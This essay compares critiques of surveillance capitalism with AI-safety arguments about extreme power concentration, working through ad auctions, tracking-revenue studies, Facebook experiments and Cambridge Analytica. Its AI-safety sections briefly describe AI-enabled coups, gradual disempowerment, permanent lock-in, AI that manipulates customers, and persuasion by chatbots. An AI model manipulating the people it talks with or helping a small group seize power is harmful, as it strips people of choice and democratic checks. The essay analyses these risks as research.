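# Surveillance capitalism, data power and the argument that AI will concentrate power

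## The two bodies of argument and the question between them

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, gave the name "surveillance capitalism" to an economic order in which firms claim human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of what people will do, and sell those predictions to businesses. Since about 2015, she and other critics have argued that this gave companies such as Google and Facebook power over people without democratic consent. A second body of argument comes from artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers, most of whom set out their concerns in 2025. They worry about extreme power concentration, in which a small group makes all the important decisions about the future without effective checks. They think advanced AI could cause this because AI systems may do the work that rulers and owners have always needed other people to do.

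### The critics of the data economy

Zuboff (2015), in *Big Other*, described surveillance capitalism as a new "logic of accumulation", or way of turning something into capital. Her main case was Google, and she worked from two articles by its chief economist, Hal Varian. He had listed four uses for the data that computers record when they mediate transactions: extracting and analyzing it, writing contracts that rely on closer monitoring, personalizing services, and running continuous experiments. Varian was writing about business opportunities, but Zuboff took his list as the outline of a new form of power, which she called Big Other and which she thought had met little opposition. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (published in German in 2018 and in English in 2019) brought the argument to general readers.

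These predictions come from machine learning models, which are programs whose rules nobody writes by hand. Engineers start with a large formula that has many adjustable numbers, run examples through it, and have a computer change the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the examples. If the examples record who clicked on which advertisement, the finished model gives the probability that a new person will click on a new advertisement. Targeted advertising, which uses data about each person to choose what they see, relies on these probabilities because advertisers will pay more to reach someone who is likely to respond. Zuboff's account starts with what she calls behavioral surplus, the data that firms gather beyond what they need to improve the service.

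Three other lines of criticism date from the same years. Nick Srnicek, whose book *Platform Capitalism* appeared in 2016, argues in *The challenges of platform capitalism* (2017) that companies which stand between groups of users can record everything that passes between them, and that this position gives the companies their economic and political power. The media scholars Couldry and Mejias compare data extraction to the colonial seizure of land in *Data colonialism* (2018). In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they insist that they mean the comparison literally, and that data extraction is the start of a reordering of human life whose only precedent is the colonialism of the late fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. The legal scholar Cohen argues in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2018) that the law treats personal information as a pool of raw material that anyone may take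 and use. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notice, her book *Between Truth and Power* (2019) also argues that legal institutions helped to produce the information economy, and that this work is now changing the institutions themselves.

The businesses Srnicek has in mind are platforms. *What Are Digital Platforms?* (2018), an explainer from the Washington think tank ITIF, defines them as online businesses that facilitate dealings between at least two groups, usually suppliers and consumers. Airbnb, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber all fit this definition, though some make their money from advertising and others from fees.

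These authors hold different theories. Couldry and Mejias think Zuboff's target is too small. They read her as describing a few rogue companies that reform might correct, while they find the same extraction in logistics, employee monitoring, and firms unrelated to social media. Zuboff would dispute this reading, since she writes in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) that the model has already spread from Silicon Valley to every economic sector. But all these critics claim that control over behavioral data gives firms or states illegitimate power over people, and "data-power critiques" is a fair name for their arguments.

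### The AI safety researchers

The argument that AI will concentrate power has two well-known forerunners, neither of which is about advertising or personal data. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than any human might gain a lead so large that it could determine the world's future alone. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put a world permanently stuck in a terrible social order in the same class of catastrophe as extinction.

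That class is called existential risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity would be unable to recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopian society. Because the definition includes permanent dystopia, a question about who governs can be listed alongside engineered pandemics. The definition is also strict enough to exclude a bad government that falls after forty years, however much harm it did.

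Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a route to concentrated power that begins with good intentions. Governments that fear terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen might respond with intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority. Those precautions could then become a regime that nobody can remove. Because both wide and narrow access to dangerous systems carry risks, they propose, more as an aim than a plan, a balance in which the most dangerous systems are either absent or under a democratically accountable body.

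Most of the specific arguments date from 2025. In January, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They think economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well largely because they have always depended on human labor and thought. If AI gradually replaces that participation, human influence shrinks until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in a report for the research group Forethought, examined the deliberate version, the AI-enabled coup, in which a few people seize a state with AI systems in place of human supporters. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine described an economic mechanism they called the "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that earn their income from AI lose the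 incentive to invest in people, as some oil states have.

*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, brings these arguments together. It describes the field as of September 2025 and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, though with "high uncertainty" about its scope and possible solutions. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the problem. The profile covers only cases in which some humans end up with the power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also allow for an outcome in which no human has it.

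Most of this literature concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. Few organizations can afford to build them. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok-4, the most expensive model up to that point. The model that predicts clicks gives its owner information about a person. A frontier model is also a machine learning model, but it can do some of the work its owner would otherwise have to hire a person to do, such as writing a program or drafting a contract.

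The two groups seem to have read little of each other's work. The reading list at the end of the 80,000 Hours profile has about twenty items, none of them by Zuboff, Srnicek, Couldry, Mejias or Cohen. The critics published their best-known work before most of the AI papers existed.

### What "power" means

Much of the confusion between the two literatures comes from the word "power", which covers at least three things in them.

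One is power over what people do. Zuboff calls the form she studies instrumentarian power, which works by monitoring and modifying behavior and requires neither violence nor ideology. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* she gives the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game whose makers steered players toward restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. Any single player could walk past, but the business works as long as enough players go in.

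Power over the rules people live under is a different kind of power, because it does not depend on prediction. A government has it whether or not it can predict what people will buy. In Zuboff's view, companies acquire a private version of it when they decide what to record and what to disclose. She calls these choices "decision rights" and says that privacy has been redistributed more than eroded, since the right to choose still exists but a few firms now hold most of it. Cohen's work on the legal status of personal information also concerns this kind of power, as does the outcome 80,000 Hours fears most, in which the vast majority of people have no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives.

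Another kind of power is the ability to act without other people's help. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Each had to persuade its workers that the work was at least acceptable, and any of them could quit. An organization with a large AI workforce would have fewer people to persuade. 80,000 Hours calls this the power "to get stuff done" and rightly distinguishes it from political power, because a company could have a great deal of it and still obey every law and leave its customers' habits unchanged.

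In practice, one kind of power often helps its holder gain another. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI could let a totalitarian government watch and control a population without enlisting millions of citizens to work for it. In that case, the power to act alone supports power over the rules. Each literature also discusses the kind of power that the other focuses on. The critics write mostly about behavior and rules, but Zuboff also says that surveillance capitalists no longer rely on people as consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about companies that use AI to manipulate customers into spending more, a concern similar to Zuboff's.

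In economics, market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It measures none of the three directly. Economists usually calculate it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with 25 percent each give 4 × 625 = 2,500. One firm with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The index is useful because anyone with the sales figures can compute it, but it covers one market at a time, and somebody has to define that market's boundaries.

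A monopoly in one market is also far from extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours notes that no company's revenue reaches 1 percent of world output. Walmart, the largest by revenue, took in $680 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the world's $110 trillion. Even this overstates Walmart's share, since its revenue includes what it pays to suppliers, while world output counts only the value each producer adds. States are larger, but none accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. The AI researchers are predicting a very large change, and they bear the burden of showing how it would happen.

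### The question

By 2019 Google held years of search histories, ran an automated advertising auction and sold a voice assistant for the home. In 2018 it had absorbed Nest, whose thermostats use motion sensors to learn a household's habits. If a future AI firm or state had more data, wider reach and better systems than Google had then, would the danger differ in kind or only in degree?

Without a test for a difference in kind, any large enough increase will look like a new sort of danger. One workable test is whether the existing restraints on the powerful, such as competition law, privacy law, strikes, boycotts and elections, still work. The danger has grown only in degree if they work but need strengthening, and it differs in kind if some restraint fails however much it is strengthened. A model that predicts ad clicks with half the errors looks like a difference of degree, because its owner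 earns more from advertisers but still needs them. A workforce that cannot strike looks more like a difference in kind, but only if AI systems can replace enough of the workers and the workers' ability to walk out was restraining the owner in the first place.

Much policy depends on whether AI poses the same danger as data companies on a larger scale. If it does, lawmakers can draw on a decade of experience with those companies, and the AI researchers have neglected a literature they need. If it doesn't, that experience could mislead lawmakers, because it comes from a world in which firms and governments still depended on large numbers of people.

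The two arguments can be compared on four points. The first, and the closest to the test above, is whether the powerful still need people as workers, customers, taxpayers or soldiers. The second is whether the outcome can be reversed. Zuboff writes that democracies can contest surveillance capitalism and may even outlaw it, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe groups that "lock in" their control, perhaps permanently. The third is the cause of the danger. If it is the business model, an AI company that lives on subscriptions should worry people less than one that sells predictions to advertisers, but the source of revenue hardly matters if the danger comes from what the systems can do. The fourth is what data-protection law teaches about governing concentrated power. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Couldry and Mejias note that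 its opening sentence declares the protection of people in the processing of their personal data a fundamental right. Economists have since had time to measure the regulation's effect on the companies that collect the data, including whether it strengthened or weakened the largest of them.

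## How behavioral data becomes a prediction that can be sold

### Google's early years

A search company can record the words people type and the results they click. Google collected such logs from the start but, according to Zuboff, at first treated them as waste and stored them carelessly. Its staff then realized that the logs could improve the search engine. If most people who search for "jaguar" skip the first result and click the fourth, the fourth probably belongs higher on the page. People supplied data by searching, and Google used all the value of that data to improve their results, so it had nothing left over to sell. Zuboff calls this the behavioral value reinvestment cycle.

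In 2001, the dot-com crash made Google's investors impatient for revenue. Until then, advertisers had chosen the search terms beside which their ads would appear. Google now began to use its logs of users' behavior to work out which ads would be most relevant to the person searching, since advertisers would pay more for those placements. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Outsiders learned the scale of this growth only when the company went public that year.

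Zuboff attributes the growth to the new use of the logs. The figures fit her account, but they don't show how much of the growth came from the logs and how much came from more people searching and more businesses wanting to advertise online. A search ad also needs less personal data than most ads. Someone who types "running shoes" has told Google what they want to buy, even if Google knows nothing else about them.

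In Zuboff's account, Google went on to seek out data that it had once picked up by accident. Her evidence includes a 2001 discussion that Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, later described. Larry Page, one of the founders, said that if Google had a category, it would be personal information. Sensors, storage and cameras were cheap, he said, and "Your whole life will be searchable." Edwards also wrote that Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". Google's later move into thermostats and voice assistants, which collect data that no search would produce, is consistent with Page's remarks, though the remarks alone don't show that Google had a business plan to do this.

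### What the buyers get

Whether data counts as behavioral surplus, meaning data beyond what the service needs, depends on how the company uses it. The same click on a search result can be part of the reinvestment cycle when Google uses it to rank results and surplus when Google uses it to choose an ad.

A company could reply that a relevant ad is itself a better service, and there is some evidence for this. Ravichandran and Korula (2019) report in *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* that when their employer, Google, stopped personalizing ads for a random sample of users, those users clicked to close an ad 21 percent more often than others did. People may well prefer ads that interest them, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would accept the tracking that such ads require.

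Machine learning models turn the surplus into what Zuboff calls prediction products, which are forecasts of what people will feel, think and do. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* (2019), a chapter of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that Google can claim it doesn't sell personal data because it keeps the data and sells the predictions. The predictions lower an advertiser's risk by reducing the money it wastes on people who are unlikely to buy.

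A behavioral futures market is a market in which businesses buy these predictions. Zuboff was already writing about "markets of behavioral prediction and modification" in 2015, and her main example has always been the auction of advertising space. Such a market differs from a prediction market, where people bet on events. For example, a trader might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election, and the price suggests that traders put the chance of a win at about 60 percent. An ad auction has no contract that pays out when the forecast comes true. The seller's model calculates the probability before anyone bids, and the person whose behavior is predicted takes no part in the trade. The ad buyer also usually wants to influence what happens, which would be unacceptable in an election market.

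Even "selling predictions" is a loose description of an ad auction. The advertiser buys a chance to show its ad, and the prediction helps decide who sees the ad and how much the chance costs. The prediction itself may never leave the seller's computers. But Zuboff's term covers more than ad sales. She expects advertisers to be only the first customers, since anyone who profits from knowing or influencing what people will do has a reason to pay.

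### An ad auction in numbers

Suppose a website sells ad space to businesses that pay only when someone clicks. An ad that nobody clicks earns the site nothing, so its auction ranks each ad by the bid per click multiplied by the predicted click rate. A mortgage broker that bids $5 with a predicted rate of 0.2 percent scores one cent per view. A shoe shop that bids $2 with a predicted rate of 1 percent scores two cents and wins. If winners pay what they bid, a thousand views of the shoe ad bring ten clicks and $20.

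Suppose that a third of a website's visitors are runners, a third are cyclists and a third are gardeners. Each group clicks on ads for its own hobby 3 percent of the time and ignores the rest. If the website can't tell the groups apart, any of the three ads gets a 1 percent click rate and earns $20 per thousand views. If behavioral data lets the website recognize the groups, it can show each visitor the right ad. The click rate then rises to 3 percent, and revenue rises to $60 per thousand views. The visitors' interests haven't changed, so the extra $40 comes entirely from sorting them correctly.

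The result depends on competition, though. Many auctions charge the winner only what it needs to beat the next-best bidder. If a rival shoe shop bids $1.50 for the same runners, the winner pays $1.50 per click, and a thousand views by runners bring in $45. If nobody else wants to reach runners, the winner pays whatever minimum the website has set, which might bring in less than the original $20. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) cites this effect as a reason to doubt that better targeting always helps the seller, because targeting makes each view more valuable to somebody but leaves fewer bidders competing for it.

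### Why companies want more data

In Zuboff's account, companies that sell predictions are under constant pressure to collect more data, because more examples improve predictions and a company with fewer examples falls behind. She calls this pressure the extraction imperative. Companies that respond to it benefit from what she calls economies of scale, meaning the advantages of having more behavioral data, though economists usually use that phrase for a cost per unit that falls as output grows.

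Companies need varied data as well as large amounts of it, since another billion search queries would reveal little about how someone drives or sleeps. The prediction imperative is the pressure to find data that predict behavior more reliably, and it leads to economies of scope, or advantages from variety. Companies extend their collection from the internet to cars, homes and streets, and seek more intimate data, such as tone of voice or signs of mood. Zuboff's examples include the competition between Amazon, Apple and Google for the car dashboard, where an assistant could recommend restaurants to the driver.

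The prediction imperative also leads to economies of action, which are the advantages a company gains by intervening in behavior. Zuboff reasons that the surest way to predict what someone will do is to get them to do it. An app might show a "buy" button at the end of a run, when the runner feels good. Companies have a clear reason to try such interventions, though how well they work is a separate question. In the auction above, raising the runners' click rate from 3 to 4 percent is worth another $20 per thousand views, whether the increase comes from a better forecast or a well-timed button.

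Both imperatives depend on the assumption that each new kind of data improves predictions enough to pay for its collection, which may not be true. Once the bids in an ad auction reflect that someone runs, data on their heart rate may improve predictions very little. The best available studies can't settle this because they compare tracking with less tracking or none, and don't measure what one more sensor would add.

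### What tracking is worth

Much of this research concerns third-party cookies, small text files stored in a person's browser by an advertising company rather than by the site they are visiting. When the same browser visits another site, the company can recognize it, add the visit to its records, and sort the person into audiences such as car enthusiasts. Without the cookie, advertisers can still choose ads based on the page's content, but they usually know much less about what the person has done elsewhere.

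Estimates of how much cookies add to the revenue of publishers, the websites that sell the ad space, range from almost nothing to more than half. The low estimate comes from Marotta and colleagues, who examined millions of ads that one large media company sold in a week. After adjusting for other differences between visitors with and without cookies, they found that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4 percent, or $0.00008 per ad (eight cents per thousand views).

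Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, reached a very different result with data from an ad exchange. Ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral advertising through an industry program brought in 52 percent less than comparable ads shown to people who allowed tracking, a loss of about $8.58 per person. But people who opt out are unusual. They accounted for only 0.23 percent of American ad views and tended to be more technologically sophisticated than other users.

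Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who loses the cookies. In the Google experiment, which ran for 96 days in 2019, average revenue at the 500 largest publishers fell by 52 percent. Ravichandran and Korula think Marotta and colleagues found such a small effect partly because they studied one company and partly because causes are hard to establish without an experiment. Google had an interest in showing that cookies matter, but later work also found large losses. *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) found that removing third-party cookies cut revenue by 29.1 percent, based on over 200 million ad views at more than 5,000 publishers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority collected test results from the industry and reported in *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) that publishers earned around 30 percent less per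 view without cookies, even with Google's replacement tools. In the auction example, a 30 percent loss would take revenue from $60 to $42, still well above the $20 that the website earned when it knew nothing about its visitors.

All these experiments removed cookies for only a small share of users. Advertisers could respond by moving their money to the people they could still track, which would widen the gap between the two groups. The gap may therefore exaggerate what publishers would lose if cookies disappeared altogether.

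A larger test came in September 2020, when Apple blocked third-party cookies in every iPhone browser. Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, followed ad prices on American websites for a year afterward. The price of an ad view on iPhones fell below the price on Android phones until the two converged in about June 2021. Meanwhile, the price rose by an average of 3.7 percent on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track many iPhone owners, but that gain also faded. The average website lost only 1.2 percent per iPhone view over the period, though large sites lost more.

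Tracking may still be valuable despite this finding. Kircher and colleagues suspect that iPhone prices recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. If so, their results show how hard it is to stop tracking, and we can infer little from them about what publishers would earn without it. They also measured only the price per view, so they can't tell whether publishers' total revenue changed.

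Tracking may also be worth more to advertisers than to publishers, because ad exchanges and other intermediaries take a share of what advertisers pay. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta's Facebook and Instagram. Normally these advertisers let Meta use records of purchases on their own websites to find likely buyers. For a small part of each campaign, the researchers had Meta look for people likely to click instead, using data from its own apps. They also withheld the ads from some users at random, to count only the customers who wouldn't have bought anyway. Without the purchase data, the median cost of gaining such a customer rose from $38.16 to $49.93, or 31 percent, and small advertisers were hurt most. Two of the researchers worked for Meta. The experiment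 can't show what would happen if every advertiser lost the data at once, since prices and targeting methods would then change.

In April 2021, Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that 80 to 85 percent of the people who saw the question refused. The click rate on Meta ads that relied on outside purchase data then fell by 37 percent relative to ads that didn't. Online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost revenue compared with shops that depended on it less, and smaller shops bore most of the loss. The 2024 draft put the loss at 39 percent, while the version published in *Management Science* gives a range of 8 to 40 percent depending on the method.

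These large effects were uneven across the industry. Advertisers moved some of their spending from Meta to Google, so a privacy measure that hurt one large data company helped another. Apps also fared better than advertising firms had predicted. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* reports that the number of apps in Apple's store recovered quickly after an initial decline.

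The studies support Zuboff's claim that behavioral data makes advertising more valuable, especially to the businesses that buy it. They are a weaker test of her claim about Google, because they mostly measure data that one company collects on another company's site or app. Google kept its search logs throughout, and Meta kept its records of what people did on Facebook. The CMA found some evidence that Google's own advertising businesses would lose less without cookies than its business of placing ads on other sites, and that search ads would lose less than YouTube ads. Google's own logs may be so rich that it hardly needs cookies for search ads, or the search query may account for most of the value of search ads, with the rest of the data adding little.

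### AI assistants

Several years before the current generation of chatbots, Zuboff described the voice assistants Amazon Alexa and Google Home as supply chains for behavioral surplus. By 2018 Amazon had made deals with builders to install its speakers in the ceilings of new houses, along with door locks, thermostats and light switches that Alexa could control. Zuboff expected Amazon to turn what it learned about people's habits at home into predictions it could sell to cleaners, plumbers and restaurants. She also pointed to an Amazon patent for software that would listen for words such as "bought" or "love" and respond with offers. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent shows only that Amazon had thought of the idea.

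Companies can learn more than this from conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people explain their problems in full sentences. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) argue in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that the companies behind these systems will be drawn toward surveillance capitalism. Better models need more training data, so competing companies have a reason to collect as much as they can and pay as little as possible for it. As people come to rely on chatbots at work, they will find it harder to refuse to share their data. Feldman and colleagues think it "almost inevitable" that companies will make personal data a condition of use.

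That argument shows why AI companies want data, but wanting data does not make them surveillance capitalists in Zuboff's sense. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on customers' conversations and earns its money from their fees. People may have good reasons to object, but the arrangement resembles Google's reinvestment cycle before 2001, because the data goes back into the service. The conversations become behavioral surplus when the company uses them to predict what customers will do and sells the benefit of that prediction to another business.

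A company could target ads in a chatbot using only the current question, or it could also use what the person wrote earlier. An ad for running shoes below an answer about running shoes needs only the question, much like an ordinary search ad. An ad for a divorce lawyer that appears because of something the person wrote about their marriage three weeks earlier is a clear case of behavioral surplus. The auction could use the same formula for both ads, but only the ad for the lawyer requires the company to keep a record of the person and search it on an advertiser's behalf. The company could do this and still promise not to sell conversations, just as Google can promise not to sell its search logs.

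Feldman and colleagues also describe a way to make money without advertising. A chatbot helps someone design a house, offers to find a builder, and takes a share of the payment. The company running the chatbot could then punish a builder who missed deadlines by withholding future work. Its power would come from standing between the customer and the builder, as it does for the platforms Srnicek describes, so it wouldn't have to predict anyone's behavior.

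## How far prediction gives control over behavior

A forecast does not by itself change what a person does. Zuboff's economies of action begin when a company intervenes to make the forecast come true. Her examples range from placing a particular phrase in someone's Facebook feed to switching off a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. She also quotes the chief data scientist of a national drugstore chain, who said that his company's technology could "make people do things". Even if it moved only 5 percent of customers, he said, those people had done something they otherwise wouldn't have.

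These examples give a company very different amounts of control. A driver whose engine is shut off remotely has no choice, but shutting it off requires no prediction. The drugstore can count on a share of its customers to respond without knowing which ones will. A phrase in a news feed may not affect anybody. Zuboff treats all of these as parts of one "means of behavioral modification", meant to produce behavior that "reliably, definitively, and certainly" brings the results that business customers want. The engine switch meets that standard, and researchers can test by experiment whether messages, feeds and conversations come close to it.

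### Instrumentarian power

Zuboff calls this power "instrumentarian," a term that combines two ideas. "Instrumentation" is the network of phones, sensors and software that records behavior and can act on it. "Instrumentalization" is the relationship in which companies treat people as a means to somebody else's profit. Together they let a company monitor, predict, change and make money from people's behavior.

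Zuboff uses the term "radical indifference" for the attitude of a company that profits from clicks and purchases and doesn't care what its users believe, as long as they do what its customers are paying for. She traces this attitude to the behaviorism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied what organisms do and set aside what they think or feel. She thinks the many critics who accused Google and Facebook of digital totalitarianism were mistaken, because totalitarian governments used violence in the service of an ideology and wanted to change what people believed.

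The contrast explains how a company could have power over people without threatening them or caring about their politics. It also makes Zuboff's theory depend heavily on how well behavior modification works, because a company whose messages fail can't send the police, as a dictator can when propaganda fails. It can only send more messages, unless it controls the machine itself, as with the car.

### Three experiments on Facebook

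On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on every adult American who opened the site, about 61 million people. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the results. Two of the researchers worked for Facebook. The company showed about 60 million people a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,044 people saw the message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,096 saw no message.

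The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they didn't have to rely on people's own reports of whether they voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than in the control group, while the message without faces had no measurable effect. People were also more likely to vote if a close friend had seen the version with faces. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 340,000 extra voters, or about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population, with 60,000 brought out directly and 280,000 through friends.

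The direct effect of Facebook's 2010 message on turnout is uncertain: with a standard error of 0.17 percentage points, it could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.72 points. But Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in turnout, even though one more appeal usually has less effect when voters already hear so many. Neither experiment shows whether Facebook could change whom people vote for. The 2010 message was also in plain view, and Facebook could choose it without predicting anything about the person who saw it.

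Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested something closer to hidden control. For one week in January 2012, in an experiment covering 689,003 people, Facebook withheld some positive posts from the feeds of one group and some negative posts from the feeds of another. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, but only by about one word in a thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by a similarly tiny amount.

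Zuboff cites the researchers' conclusion that emotions can spread through a network without the "awareness" of the people affected. Other evidence also suggests that moods spread online. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain in one city changed the emotional content of posts both there and by friends in cities where it was dry. Still, counting words is a crude way to measure feelings, and nobody could notice a shift of one word in a thousand in a single person. The ethical complaint doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, point out that such experiments manipulate what huge numbers of people see, with unknown consequences for them.

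In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) changed people's feeds for much longer, and with their consent. They enrolled about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users during the 2020 US election. For a random part of each group, they replaced the usual algorithm, which orders posts by how likely the user is to respond to them, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant change in their political polarization, political knowledge or other main attitudes.

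The algorithm therefore strongly affected how long people stayed, which matters a great deal to a company that sells advertising, but had no detectable effect on their politics. However, the feed was designed to keep people scrolling, not to change their politics, and many voters have made up their minds by the last months of a presidential campaign. The experiment also couldn't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because politicians and news sites kept writing posts for the usual algorithm.

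### Cambridge Analytica

Much of the public belief in hidden political control comes from the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, had collected the data through an app and passed it to the company. Zuboff writes that Cambridge Analytica merely borrowed methods already standard among surveillance capitalists.

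Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), began investigating the political use of personal data in 2017 and reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that Cambridge Analytica and its parent group, SCL, had bought large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters, and combined it with Kogan's data. They built their models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and some staff were worried about the leaders' public claims about the company's influence. According to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*, the regulator also thought the models were probably inaccurate.

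The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica had taken no part in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, beyond some early inquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Byline Times (2020) complained that news coverage had treated the ICO's letter, which was limited in scope, as a general acquittal. The headline of one notice, the International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020), went well beyond the ICO's findings. The ICO had found data practices so poor that it would probably have taken further action if the company had stayed in business. It had already prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty.

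The investigators could establish what data the company held and which tools it used, but they couldn't measure its effect on voters because nobody had withheld its advertisements from a random group for comparison. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had already written that "we may never know" whether the campaigns had influenced people's votes without their knowledge (quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics*, 2018). The ICO's evidence is a good reason to disbelieve the company's boasts, but it can't show that the company had no effect.

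### Doctorow's objection

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow thinks Zuboff has taken boasts like these too seriously. He replied to her book with a short one of his own, *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), and Boing Boing (2020) published his summary of it. He shares her alarm about the power of the big technology companies but thinks she gives them "far too much credit". Doctorow treats claims of control over behavior as sales talk, because a company that sells advertising has an obvious reason to tell its customers that advertising is very effective.

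Doctorow had made a similar case two years earlier in *Zuck's Empire of Oily Rags* (2018), where he observes that when targeted ads work, it is usually because the advertiser has found people who already want the product. Someone who shops for a sofa sees ads for sofas and keeps seeing them after buying one. He explains Cambridge Analytica in the same way. He writes in *Mark Zuckerberg and his empire of oily rags* (2018), which introduces the column on his own site, that the company "convinced racists to become voters" rather than turning decent people into racists.

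Doctorow thinks the companies' power really comes from monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people will believe it because the engine is dominant, without any psychological trick. When four or five companies control an industry, they can easily agree on the laws they want, and they have the money to lobby for them. Their regulators often come from the same companies, since few other people understand the industry. He still thinks the data is dangerous, because somebody could use files on people's private lives to silence opponents.

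The Facebook feed experiment and the ICO's findings both favor Doctorow over Zuboff on how powerful persuasion is. But he understates what advertising does. The experiment with Meta's advertisers showed that ads can win customers who wouldn't otherwise have bought. This effect is much weaker than mind control, but businesses pay for it. Convincing racists to vote would also change their behavior, and this is the kind of change that Bond and colleagues measured.

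### How a small effect could decide an election

Zuboff's defenders can reply that a company doesn't need to control any particular person if it can change the behavior of a few people in every thousand. Bond and colleagues make this point about their own result. An effect that small could decide a close election, such as the one in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

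Suppose that 5 million people of voting age in a state use the same platform and are evenly split between candidates A and B. The platform's owner, who wants A to win, uses behavioral data to pick out 2.5 million people who probably favor A and shows a voting message only to them. If the message raises their turnout by 0.39 points, as in 2010, another 9,750 people vote. If 80 percent of those extra voters favor A, A gains 7,800 votes and B gains 1,950. A's net gain is 5,850 votes, more than ten times Bush's margin. Even at 0.06 points, the bottom of the plausible range, A's net gain would be 900 votes.

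Prediction matters in this example because the platform uses it to choose who sees the message. If the platform had picked the 2.5 million people at random, the extra votes would have split evenly and A would have gained nothing. More than 99 percent of the people who saw the message would have done the same without it, and none of them could tell from their own feed that others hadn't received it. The owner could therefore change the result without controlling any voter and without anyone noticing.

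This kind of influence couldn't overcome a margin of 60,000 votes. A's supporters would also prompt some of their friends on the other side to vote, and the opposing campaign would send its own reminders. The effect may be larger in elections that few people have heard of. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw reminders about a special election on a simulated version of Facebook. Among the 267 people in that group, the number who had heard of the election rose from 55 to 131, compared with a rise from 44 to 50 in a control group of the same size. However, people who have heard of an election may still not vote in it.

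The example also partly reconciles Zuboff and Doctorow. The owner needs behavioral data to choose its audience, as she would expect. It also needs to reach most of the state's voters, which is much easier for a company without serious competitors.

### Persuasion by language models

A voting reminder takes a few seconds to read, but a chatbot built on a large language model can argue with each person at length. Researchers have measured much larger effects from these conversations than from reminders.

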